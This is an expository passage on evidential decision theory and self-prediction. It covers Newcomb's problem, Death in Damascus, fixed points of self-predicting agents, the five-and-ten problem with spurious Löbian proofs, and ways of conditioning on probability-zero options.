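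This argument assumes *logical omniscience*, the ability to see every consequence of what one knows, which no real reasoner has. Demski and Garrabrant reply that the issue remains without it, because a limited reasoner may still work out its own action. It can do this without tracing every step, just as someone who knows that a program prints the larger of two numbers can tell what it will print for 7 and 12 without running it. The agent will usually still have some doubt about whether the hardware will run the program correctly, so it will be nearly certain rather than completely certain.

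An agent can't predict itself by simulating itself in full. If a program begins by running a complete copy of itself, that copy begins by running another, and none of them ever reaches an answer. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a fully detailed self-model would be as big as the whole agent, yet would have to fit inside it. An agent that predicts itself from its source code therefore needs a shortcut, which it may or may not find.

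### Learning from past choices

An agent can predict its own choice from its track record, without introspection or access to its source code. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* describes a man who comes into some money and predicts that he will probably gamble it away at the racetrack. He agrees that it would be better to save it or repair his house, but says that anyone who knows him would make the same prediction. Something seems wrong with his attitude, because he is speculating about what he will do, even though it is up to him.

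Some predictions from a record avoid this fault. Suppose an agent has faced Newcomb's problem ten times and taken one box each time. At the start, it gave equal credence to the hypothesis that it always one-boxes and the hypothesis that it picks at random. Ten one-box choices in a row are 1,024 times more likely if it always one-boxes, so its credence that it will one-box again is now about 99.95%. It can hold this credence and still compare the options on their merits. But it has to assume that the new problem resembles the old ones and that its dispositions haven't changed.

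*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory of agents that learn about themselves in this way. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe" and gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its observations. Averaging over the hypotheses yields a self-model, which predicts the next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next observation given that action. The agent then picks the action with the best prospects according to the environment model. It is evidential because it treats its action as evidence about which universe it is in. The choice rule comes from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), which also describes agents whose model of the environment includes beliefs about their own future actions.

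In the version that plans fully ahead, the agent ignores its self-model when choosing, but the self-model becomes accurate anyway. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions, including those about its own policy, converge to the truth if its prior gives the true universe positive weight, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. Such an agent would learn to predict its own choices as a by-product of learning about everything else.

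They also require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent must give positive probability to every possible sequence of actions and observations. The agent can meet this requirement by giving some credence to a single hypothesis on which everything happens at random. In the Newcomb example, this hypothesis keeps the agent's credence in one-boxing below 1, even though that credence rises with each repetition.

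### Is this prediction or decision?

An agent that infers "I will take one box" from the expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000 must have calculated those payoffs first. But under EDT, comparing them is all the agent has to do to decide. So the agent seems to become certain of its choice only at the moment it decides.

Hieronymi separates predicting from deciding by the reasons each involves. Someone might predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, but she would decide to lose for reasons that count in favour of losing. For the evidential agent, the same figures can provide both kinds of reason. The expected payoff of $990,000 is a reason to one-box, and since the agent acts on such figures, the fact that it has computed this one is evidence that it will one-box. So by the time it has this evidence, it also has everything it needs to decide, which gives the objection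 some force.

An agent that has finished its calculation may not have decided, though. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from *agentive* uncertainty, which comes from not having made full use of one's power to decide. An agent that has calculated but not yet committed itself could have agentive uncertainty without epistemic uncertainty. Hansson adds that the two can be hard to tell apart when it is unclear whether the agent now controls its future actions. This will often be unclear if the agent calculates now and acts in an hour.

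The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* accepts the objection's identification of prediction with decision. It claims that, for agents that follow functional decision theory or one of its relatives, modelling their own thoughts well enough is, in the limit, the same as making the decision. One commenter disagrees because a person can know exactly what she will do and wish she would do something else. For example, the part of her that talks about getting up may correctly predict that the part in control will stay in bed. Predicting and deciding are different in this case, as they are for the gambler, but the difference is much smaller for an agent that reliably does what it ranks highest.

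The objection also doesn't affect confidence that comes from a track record. An agent that has one-boxed ten times is confident of its choice before it compares its options. An agent can also be confident beforehand if it can see roughly how the comparison will turn out. One-boxing has an expected payoff $979,000 higher than two-boxing, and a glance at the figures may make the agent nearly sure of the result before it does the multiplication. And as Rabinowicz argued, starting to deliberate gives an agent no reason to drop a prediction it already had.

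Even when prediction and decision coincide, an agent can recheck its calculations before it acts. EDT then has to rank the options for an agent whose act credence is already 0.999, or even 1. Levi's version of the weak thesis allows a credence of 1. He requires only that every option remain a serious possibility, and he thinks a serious possibility can have probability zero. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, for example, the share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but a sequence where it doesn't is still possible.

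### Belief and choice as a fixed point

In the usual models of rational choice, the agent is outside its environment, like someone playing a video game, so a complete model of the environment can leave the agent out. When the agent is part of the world, a complete model of that world has to include the agent's calculation and the beliefs that go into it. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong. No map can be right in that case, but many different maps would be right if the builders intended to follow whichever map they were given.

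Let g(p) be the chance that the agent does A when its credence in doing A is p. The credence is accurate only if

g(p) = p

A value of p that satisfies this equation is a *fixed point*. If g is continuous, at least one exists, because g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 1, so the graph of g must meet the diagonal somewhere. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a general form of this argument to show that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, recounts this history and notes that there are usually several fixed points.

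In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will put in more or less money depending on the answer. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate once the investors had responded. But 0.8 is unstable, because if the oracle said 0.79 instead, the real chance would be lower than 0.79, and repeated corrections would bring the forecast down to 0.1. Heitzig worries that an oracle free to choose among such answers could influence events, and proposes that it report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

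Being able to choose between fixed points may not be a defect in an agent that predicts its own act. *On decision-prediction fixed points* argues that the agent's real decision is choosing the most effective one. For example, people who think they are competent may work at improving and become competent, while people who think they aren't may give up, and both groups turn out to be right. This is strange, as the post acknowledges, because beliefs aren't supposed to be arbitrary.

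Fixed points are less arbitrary for an evidential agent than this suggests. In Newcomb's problem with fixed conditional probabilities, the agent takes one box whenever its credence that it will do so is strictly between 0 and 1. None of these credences is a fixed point, so the agent can't make itself a two-boxer by being 90% confident that it is one. Certainty of one-boxing is a fixed point. Certainty of two-boxing is another if the agent ignores options with probability zero, but the slightest doubt would lead it to take one box.

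There may also be no fixed point. Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy and a rebellious subject, Bob. If Bob learns that someone gives an act a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. The machine does well until the researchers show Bob its predictions. In the notation above, g jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5 and never meets the diagonal. Askell sets out three assumptions that can't all be true:

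1. One process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
2. Another process, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
3. The second process can use the first.

Askell is willing to give up the first and accept that nobody can always predict free agents, even with full information about them. The conclusion is modest because it covers only cases where the prediction influences the act. If Bob is his own predictor, Askell finds it more plausible to deny that he can rebel, because he may be unable to stop himself from forming an accurate prediction between intending to act and acting.

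Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, compares self-reference in decisions to the paradoxes about truth, and Bob resembles the sentence "this sentence is not true". One technical remedy is to let some answers be random. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the device. When the probability is exactly at the threshold in the question, the device may answer at random. If a program asks the device whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts, the device can say yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly at the threshold, so neither answer is wrong.

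Such oracles also help supply the grain of truth that learning agents need. AIXI, the standard model of an ideal learning agent, considers every computable environment but isn't itself computable, so none of its hypotheses fits a world containing agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give their agents hypotheses that include the agents themselves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) does something similar for Self-AIXI, an agent that relies on a learned model of its own behaviour instead of long-range planning.

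An evidential agent would behave like Bob only if its payoffs depended on its own prediction in the right way, for example because it enjoyed proving itself wrong. Askell thinks such a preference need not be irrational. But an agent that only wants money has no motive to act against its prediction if doing so earns it none.

### Can the confidence last?

Causal agents can end up in Bob's position even if they have no desire to rebel. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) gives a version of the problem with unequal costs. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or she can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death predicts her perfectly. Yesterday he wrote down the city where he will be, and he can't change it. She values her life at $1,000.

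| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee | $999 | −$1 |

Let s be her credence that she will stay. Because Death predicts perfectly, s is also her credence that he will be in Damascus. CDT uses this unconditional credence for both options:

U(stay) = 1,000(1 − s)

U(flee) = 1,000s − 1

EDT uses the probability of Death's location given each act. If she stays, he is certainly in Damascus, and if she flees, he is certainly in Aleppo. So V(stay) = 0 and V(flee) = −1 for every s strictly between 0 and 1.

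| Credence in staying | Stay, under CDT | Flee, under CDT | Stay, under EDT | Flee, under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 99 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 899 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 998 | 0 | −1 |

A causal agent that is 90% confident of staying finds fleeing better by $799. If it knows that it follows CDT, it should now expect to flee. But then Death is probably in Aleppo, and staying looks better, so the agent undermines its prediction by making it. Soares and Levinstein conclude that such an agent can't rationally be certain beforehand of what it will do. If it keeps revising its credences in small enough steps, its credence in staying ends up at 0.5005, where the options are equally good. They assume it then stays with that probability, and it dies whether it stays or flees.

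The evidential agent can make the same inference safely. It calculates that staying is better by $1, becomes confident that it will stay, and gets the same result if it calculates again. It expects to die but isn't tempted to flee, because fleeing would be evidence that Death was in Aleppo and that the agent had wasted a dollar. Soares and Levinstein think that EDT gets this kind of case right, though they reject the theory on other grounds.

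In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz doubts that a causal agent can even remain undecided if Death can foresee how the indecision will end. The agent would know that it was about to die, so going straight to either city would look better than remaining undecided. Schwarz also describes a case that favours CDT, in which Death can predict firm decisions and coin tosses but not what an undecided agent will end up doing. A causal agent then survives half the time, while an evidential agent that makes up its mind dies. An evidential agent's confidence may therefore be stable and still lead to its death, if the predictor is better at foreseeing decisions than the outcome of indecision.

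### How well the agent knows itself

In Death in Damascus, the evidential agent prefers to stay by only one dollar in a thousand. But suppose Death is fallible, and the agent thinks he is 99% accurate about people who stay and 98.8% accurate about people who flee. Then staying is worth $10 and fleeing $11, so the agent should flee. The agent would therefore have to know its own credences to within about a thousandth to predict its choice from its decision theory.

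Isaacs and Levinstein doubt that anyone knows themselves so well. They point out that nobody can feel the difference between a credence of .523924357 and one of .523924358, and that in a sudden crisis people may not know even roughly what they think or want. They conclude that agents are never perfectly reliable at identifying what decision theory tells them to do. This matters less when one option is better by a wide margin. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher expected value if the two conditional probabilities differ by more than 0.001, and they differ by 0.98. An agent with only a vague idea of its credences can therefore be nearly certain that it will one-box, yet have little idea what it would do when facing a fallible Death.

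Ignorance of this kind can also lead to bad bets. Jane has a credence of ½ that it will rain, but she is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence is *not* ½ and loses $1 if it is. She expects to gain 50 cents, so she takes the bet, but she is bound to lose because her credence is in fact ½. Isaacs and Levinstein propose "self-confident" versions of EDT and CDT, which evaluate acts by the agent's credences conditional on her actual credences, utilities and options, whether or not she knows what these are. Under either version, Jane would decline the bet.

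Isaacs and Levinstein rest part of their case on a theorem of I. J. Good's, which implies that an agent should expect to do at least as well by using credences conditional on the truth about her situation. They acknowledge that the theorem can fail for EDT when acts are evidence about the state of the world, since evidential agents will sometimes pay to avoid information, but they think this counts against standard EDT and not against their proposal. However, self-confident agents would often be worse at predicting themselves, because their acts depend on facts about their own minds that they may not know. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that such an agent might bet her life for a nickel while expecting to die.

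An agent can also be wrong about its options. In another of their examples, John sees $100 on the pavement and bends down to pick it up, but his back gives out and he ends up in hospital. He could have correctly predicted what he would choose and still been wrong about what he would do.

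## What happens when the other options have probability zero?

An evidential agent that is certain it will take one option has no defined value for the others. This can lead it to choose badly even when there is no predictor and no hidden cause. The standard example is the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, but Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show how hard this is to guarantee for an agent that can work out its own behaviour.

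### A belief that makes itself true

Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5. It then evaluates its options as follows:

1. Its credence that it takes the $10 is 0. So is its credence that it takes the $10 and ends up $10 richer.
2. The probability of ending up $10 richer, given that it takes the $10, is therefore 0/0, and V($10) is undefined.
3. The agent needs some number to compare with V($5), so its decision procedure supplies one. The agent's probabilities put no limits on this number. Suppose it is 0.
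4. V($5) is 5, so the agent takes the $5.
5. Its belief that it would take the $5 was true.

Certainty of taking the $10 is just as consistent. The table shows what the agent does with different beliefs and different supplied numbers.

| The agent is certain it takes | Value supplied for the other bill | What it takes | Was it right about itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 | Yes |
| $5 | $10 | $10 | No |
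| $10 | $0 | $10 | Yes |
| $10 | $20 | $5 | No |

An agent with accurate beliefs about itself could be in the first row or the third, and accuracy gives it no reason to prefer the third.

The forum post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* shows that both outcomes are possible using reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that consult them. If such an oracle may give any answer when a program asks it to condition on something with probability zero, one consistent set of answers has the agent always take the $10 and expect the $5 to turn out badly. Another has it always take the $5 and expect the $10 to turn out badly.

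### A Bayesian agent in a deterministic world

An agent can give its other options probability zero without having an odd belief about itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. If the agent has an accurate enough description of its world, it gives probability zero to every action it will not take. With ten actions to choose from, it can therefore calculate the value of only one, so it can't tell whether that one is the best.

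Soares and Fallenstein conclude only that evidential reasoning can't identify the best action in this situation, not that the agent will choose badly. Whether it does depends on how it handles a missing value, which the five-and-ten problem also specifies.

Formal versions of EDT usually rule out zero probabilities by assumption. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, for example, requires every action to have a probability above zero. The "grain of uncertainty" that Meulemans and colleagues require has the same effect, but they point out that an agent can lose it in the limit. An agent that follows a fixed policy for long enough may become certain of it, and the probabilities of the other actions then go to zero. The agent still needs values for those actions to show that its policy is best.

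### A market with one rich trader

Soares and Fallenstein's agent knows its world in full detail. A *logical inductor* is instead a method for a reasoner that is still working out the consequences of what it knows. It simulates a betting market to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about what a program will output. Traders in this market buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a claim is true, and the price of a contract is the claim's probability. Traders who bet well become richer and have more influence on prices. The method guarantees that no trader that a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

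Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and gets its estimates from such a market. Taking the $5 has utility 0.5 and taking the $10 has utility 1. The agent takes the $5 if the market's estimate of utility given that act is higher than its estimate given taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. For some logical inductors, the agent takes the $5 forever instead of learning to take the $10.

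To build one, we give a single trader most of the money at the start. Each day this trader spends its wealth on *conditional contracts*, which are bets that the market cancels and refunds if a condition turns out false. Its trades push the estimate of utility given the $5 to about 0.5, and the estimate given the $10 to about 0, so the agent takes the $5. The trader loses nothing on the contracts about the $5, because they were fairly priced, and the market refunds the contracts about the $10 because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader then has all its money back and can do the same the next day.

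Another trader may know that the $10 has a utility of 1. It can buy contracts about the $10 for almost nothing, and it would gain almost 1 on each if the agent took the $10. But the agent takes the $5, so the market cancels those purchases too. The better-informed trader never earns anything from its knowledge, so it never becomes rich enough to move the price. The market's guarantee still holds, because no trader can profit from the mistake.

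The market may still give a small probability to the agent taking the $10, so the conditional estimate can be calculated without dividing by zero. But no trader ever loses money when that estimate is wrong.

The construction has some limits. The market has to settle each day's bets before the next day's trading, although if it is slower, the trader can use the same trick on days that are further apart. The construction is also a worst case, so it shows that some logical inductors fail, not that a typical one would. In this problem, the trader is also easy to stop. It is simple to prove that if the agent takes the $10, its utility is 1. If the market has to respect implications that are already proved, all the probability it gives to taking the $10 must go to outcomes with a utility of 1, and the trader can no longer push the estimate down. The trader is a more serious threat when the agent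 can't prove what its acts lead to and has to generalise from experience.

### An agent that acts on proofs

Proofs can also mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that has its own source code and the source code of its universe, which simply pays out the value of the bill that the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of this form:

"If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y."

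Here x and y can each be $0, $5 or $10. If the agent finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems that no such proof should exist.

The reason involves two facts about formal logic. A statement of the form "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, even if X and Y are unrelated. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

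Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent will find a proof if it searches for long enough. Since $5 is more than $0, it will take the $5.
3. The universe will pay it $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent will not take the $10, so "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true because its condition is false.
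5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The formal system has the source code of both programs, so it can prove this itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no logical error, and P is true. The system can also prove another true statement, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10", but the agent's rule uses only proofs that favour the $5. Once it is settled that the agent will not take the $10, a conditional about taking it does not show what the bill is worth.

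The proof of Löb's theorem explains step 6, where the system can seem to get P from nothing. It uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "if S is provable, then P". If the system could prove S, it could also prove that S is provable, and from these two it could prove P. So if S is provable, P is provable, and by step 5 P is then true. But "if S is provable, then P" is S itself, so the system has now proved S. It can then prove that S is provable, and P follows.

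*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists what a reasoner needs for this argument, besides the ability to form sentences like S. It must believe whatever follows directly from its beliefs, believe that it has those beliefs, and believe every theorem of its logic. The usual logics of knowledge and belief in philosophy, game theory and computer science include all three conditions. The paper shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once they allow sentences like S. So Löb's theorem applies to many idealised reasoners besides those that search for proofs in arithmetic.

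Löb's theorem in its usual form puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real search has to stop at some point. Andrew Critch published a version for proofs of limited length in 2016, so limiting the search doesn't protect the agent if the limit is large enough.

### Why more thinking does not correct the belief

An agent that is certain it will take the $5 won't find its mistake by comparing its predictions with what happens, however often it checks. It predicts that it will take the $5 and get $5, and it is right about both. Its only mistake is about what would happen if it chose another option, which it never does.

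Overestimates don't last, because the agent performs the overestimated act and finds out its actual utility. In the market, a trader that pushed the estimate for the $5 up to 2 would make the agent take the $5, and would then lose money because the utility was only 0.5. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes a similar overestimate in an agent that acts on proofs. The agent reasons that it will never take the $5, that "it takes the $5" is therefore false, and that a false statement implies any utility, however high. It concludes that it should take the $5. If its proof system is consistent, it can't complete this reasoning and act on it, because it would then be doing something it had proved it would not do. But the system can consistently prove that the $10 leads to $0, because that proof stops the agent from taking the $10.

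Demski and Garrabrant's agent does worse when it thinks for longer. If it stops searching early, it doesn't find the spurious proof and takes the $10 by default.

Experience doesn't help either if the agent never tries the other bill. Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1990s. Meulemans and colleagues recount results by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about agents that learn while they interact. Such an agent may believe that any departure from its policy would be catastrophic, so it never departs and never gathers the evidence that would correct the belief. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) has players judge an untried act by the beliefs they formed while performing their usual one. How well this would work in the five-and-ten problem depends on which belief the agent carries over. An agent that has learned "I get the amount printed on the bill"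 will switch to the $10, but one that has learned "I get $5" will see no reason to.

An agent that gives every act a positive probability may still fail to learn what its acts lead to. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent that predicts its own acts and rewards together, using a very broad mixture of hypotheses that rules out no sequence. In their simplest environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward, which is almost the five-and-ten problem. They prove that for some sequences of acts, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the act. But no computer program could generate these sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one by its own choices. They also prove that the agent learns this environment if it rescales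 its probabilities to add up to 1. The result limits what one can prove about such an agent, but it is only weak evidence that the agent would go wrong in practice.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* gives a more optimistic view. It calls the outcome in which the agent takes the $5 "extremely unstable", because the agent's estimates become perfect as soon as it gives any probability to taking the $10. This holds if the agent's probabilities correctly connect each bill to its payoff, but the rich trader breaks that connection. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that ordinary uncertainty is enough. If an agent is only 95% sure that it is in a five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work within that 95%. They think it is more promising to make the agent actually take each bill occasionally, though this has its own problems.

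### What the bad outcome depends on

The simple version begins with an agent that is already certain it will take the $5, and doesn't explain where the certainty came from. The agent can't have become certain by comparing the two bills, because it would have needed a value for the $10 first. It could have become certain from a long record of taking the $5, but then something else must have started the habit. So the simple version shows that a bad belief can sustain itself once the agent has it. The market example has a similar gap, since it assumes that the misleading trader was rich from the start. Only the argument from Löb's theorem derives the bad belief from the agent's program alone.

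The outcome also depends on how the agent represents its payoffs. In the formula for V(A), the utility u(A, s) is separate from the probabilities. If the agent's utility function assigns 10 to taking the $10 in every state, then V($10) is 10 whatever probabilities the agent supplies for the states, as long as they add up to 1. The problem arises only when the agent treats its payoff as something to predict, as it must when learning about an unfamiliar world.

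Knowing the payoffs helps less in Newcomb's problem, where they depend on what is in the box. An agent certain that it will two-box values two-boxing at $11,000. If it assigns probability q to the box being full given one-boxing, it values one-boxing at $1,000,000 × q. It will keep two-boxing if q is below 0.011, and knowing the payoffs doesn't rule out a q that low.

The proof-based version depends on several features of the agent's design. One is that the formal system's axioms include the agent's source code, as a commenter observes in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*. Without the code, the system can't show that the agent would act on a proof of P, so step 5 fails. The commenter adds that leaving the code out solves the problem by restoring a barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. The barrier would also make it harder for the agent to reason about copies of itself, and the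 ability to do this is one of the main reasons for studying agents that know their own code.

The agent must also take the action that its proofs support. A reply in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* points out that proving that an agent takes the $5 is different from taking it. A programmer could, for example, write an agent that takes the $10 whenever it proves that it will take the $5.

The order of the search matters too. Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof and the $10 if it doesn't, so it treats the bills differently. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what both acts lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the better bill according to the first such proof it finds. This agent takes the $10, since it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its own value. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't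 get much longer when the universe is harder to predict, so in a more complicated universe with the same payoffs, the agent might find a spurious proof first.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a safer search order. Their agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for an act that leads to $10. There is an easy proof that taking the $10 does. A spurious proof that taking the $5 leads to $10 would require a proof that the agent doesn't take the $5. If the agent then took the $5, its proof system would have proved something false. So if the system is consistent, the agent takes the $10.

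This design requires the agent to tell whether a proof exists, however long it might be, and no real program can do that. It also works only when the agent is evaluating its own choice. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, the method is applied to a program that always outputs "Low". It may report that the program's best option is "Medium" when "High" would be better, because the program provably outputs neither, and anything follows from a false statement. They add that a world with chance events would require conditional probabilities instead of proofs, which brings back the problem of conditioning on something with probability zero.

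People don't seem to have this trouble. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the $10 and thinks, "If I took the $5, I'd have to be blind!" Her prediction is absurd but harmless, because it is about the worse bill. A formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about the better one. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem as evidence that nobody yet has a good account of how an agent should work out what would happen if it did something else. They don't expect intelligent machines to actually get stuck taking $5 bills.

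### Why causal decision theory always has a value

CDT never divides by the probability of an act. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, the agent has a graph of causes and effects in which its act is one node. To evaluate taking the $10, it cuts the links between the act and its causes, sets the act to "take the $10", and works out the effects. The result is $10, even if the agent was certain that it would take the $5.

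Cutting these links also means the agent doesn't have to simulate itself. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* explains that a causal agent overrides the output of its own calculation, so its model can leave the calculation out, at least when no predictor or other copy is involved.

In a deterministic world, the agent's program and the laws of physics together determine whether it takes the $5 bill or the $10 bill. If it always takes the $10, it has to evaluate taking the $5 by imagining the same program producing a different act in the same circumstances. That would break a physical law, which might have effects beyond the choice of bill. The agent has to ignore those other effects to get the expected answer.

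It must also have a graph in which its act is a single node. Soares and Fallenstein note that an accurate description of a computer would contain transistors and no such node. They also doubt that the simplification is always harmless. Some acts might take more computation than others and make the agent overheat, and a graph without transistors may not show this.

A causal agent can also keep a false belief about an act it never tries. The agents in Kalai and Lehrer's work don't treat their acts as evidence about anything the acts don't cause, yet they can still get stuck with a bad policy. For example, a causal agent convinced that $10 bills are counterfeit will take the $5 every time, but it could correct this belief by watching someone else spend a $10 bill. If an evidential agent certain of taking the $5 watched the same thing, its probability of being $10 richer given that it takes the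 $10 would still be undefined (0/0).

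## Can probability-zero options be given a value?

An evidential agent that is certain it will take the $5 cannot calculate the value of taking the $10, because EDT's formula divides by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero. Some remedies keep that probability above zero, and others supply a value even when it is zero. Supplying just any value is not enough, because an agent that values the $10 at $0 still takes the $5.

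### Ruling out credence zero

The simplest remedy is to require a deliberating agent to give every open option some positive credence. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* in effect does this by stating Jeffrey's rule only for propositions with positive credence. If the agent is certain that each bill is worth its face value, any positive credence in taking the $10 makes V($10) equal to 10, and the agent takes the $10.

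However, an agent can have good grounds for a credence of zero. Pruss (2026), in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, imagines a perfectly rational agent that will win $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. The agent can leave the coin fair or load it so that tails has a probability of 3/4. A fair coin is worth $3 and a loaded one $2, so the agent leaves the coin fair. But if it is certain of its own rationality, it gives loading the coin a probability of zero, and the $2 value it relied on is undefined. Without that value, it can't be sure what it will do, so loading has a positive probability again and its value is again defined as $2. One solution Pruss considers is to apply decision theory only to agents that give every option a non-zero credence.

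In *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* (2026), Pruss is not entirely satisfied with the reply that people are not perfectly rational and so perhaps always have some chance of making a mistake. Someone choosing between a donut and a year of torture seems to have no chance of choosing the torture, yet choosing the donut is rational. Pruss also points to Good's theorem, usually interpreted as showing that, under certain conditions, more information never makes a perfectly rational agent's choices worse in expectation. This isn't true of agents that make mistakes, so the usual interpretation needs an agent that is certain to choose the best option. Pruss thinks one could probably restate the theorem for a series of agents that come ever closer to perfection, but would prefer not to have to.

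A more general requirement, called *regularity*, allows a credence of zero only for contradictions. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, objects that regularity conflicts with ordinary learning. Someone who sees a die land on an odd number and updates in the standard way gives "it landed even" a credence of zero. Regularity would also make an omniscient being irrational for knowing which possible world is actual. A rule that covers only the agent's open options avoids the die example, but it still forbids an agent from being certain of what its own program will do.

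Some philosophers use *infinitesimal* probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If the agent's credence in taking the $10 is infinitesimal, it cancels out of the ratio and V($10) is still 10. Hájek objects that nobody can specify a particular infinitesimal. Mathematicians can prove that number systems containing infinitesimals exist, but there are many such systems and no way to single one out. This matters little in the five-and-ten problem, because any infinitesimal cancels. It matters more when an act could come about in several ways, each with infinitesimal probability, because the agent then needs to know how these probabilities compare.

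An ordinary positive credence in an option guarantees that its value exists, but not that the agent will estimate it correctly. The market with one rich trader may give the $10 a small positive probability and still get its value badly wrong. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a forum post about agents that learn from such markets, also warns that conditional estimates can be nonsensical for an act the agent almost certainly won't take.

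### Conditional probability without the ratio

Hájek denies that the ratio formula defines conditional probability. Suppose someone picks a random point on the surface of the Earth, treated as a perfect sphere. The probability that it lies exactly on the equator is zero, because a line has no area. But given that it lies on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely ½. Similarly, the probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it, is ½ even for someone who has no idea who Joe is or whether he will toss it.

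Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion. An unconditional probability is then a probability given something that is necessarily true. The philosopher Karl Popper and others worked out axioms for conditional probabilities of this kind, and philosophers call functions that satisfy Popper's axioms *Popper functions*. The most important axiom for present purposes is

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) · P(B | C)

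If C is necessarily true, this becomes

P(A and B) = P(A | B) · P(B)

When P(B) is positive, dividing both sides of the axiom P(A & B) = P(A | B) × P(B) by P(B) gives the ratio formula. When P(B) is zero, P(A | B) can still have a value, but the axiom doesn't determine it. Let B be "the agent takes the $10" and A be "the agent ends up $10 richer". For an agent certain of taking the $5, the equation becomes 0 = P(A | B) × 0, which is true whatever P(A | B) is. The axiom therefore allows both P(A | B) = 1, which leads the agent to switch to the $10, and P(A | B) = 0, which leads it to keep taking the $5.

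The value therefore has to come from something else. It could come from what the agent has been told about the problem. A commenter on Pruss's post argues that the probabilities for the loaded coin are never undefined, because the description of the case states them. An agent can also keep the conditional probabilities it had while undecided. If it was sure then that the $10 bill was worth $10, and it became certain of taking the $5 without revising this, it can go on valuing the $10 at 10. This doesn't help an agent that knew its program from the start and so was never undecided, or one that has to learn what its acts lead to.

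Another candidate is a special kind of credence for suppositions. Pruss considers giving the agent one set of probabilities for supposing that it leaves the coin fair and another for supposing that it loads the coin, with neither set derived from its other credences. A commenter suggests getting these from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" notation, which represents setting a variable to a value and tracing the effects. Pruss regards this as a version of the same idea and doubts that it solves the problem, because if an agent is *incapable* of acting irrationally, then supposing that it loads the coin is supposing something impossible.

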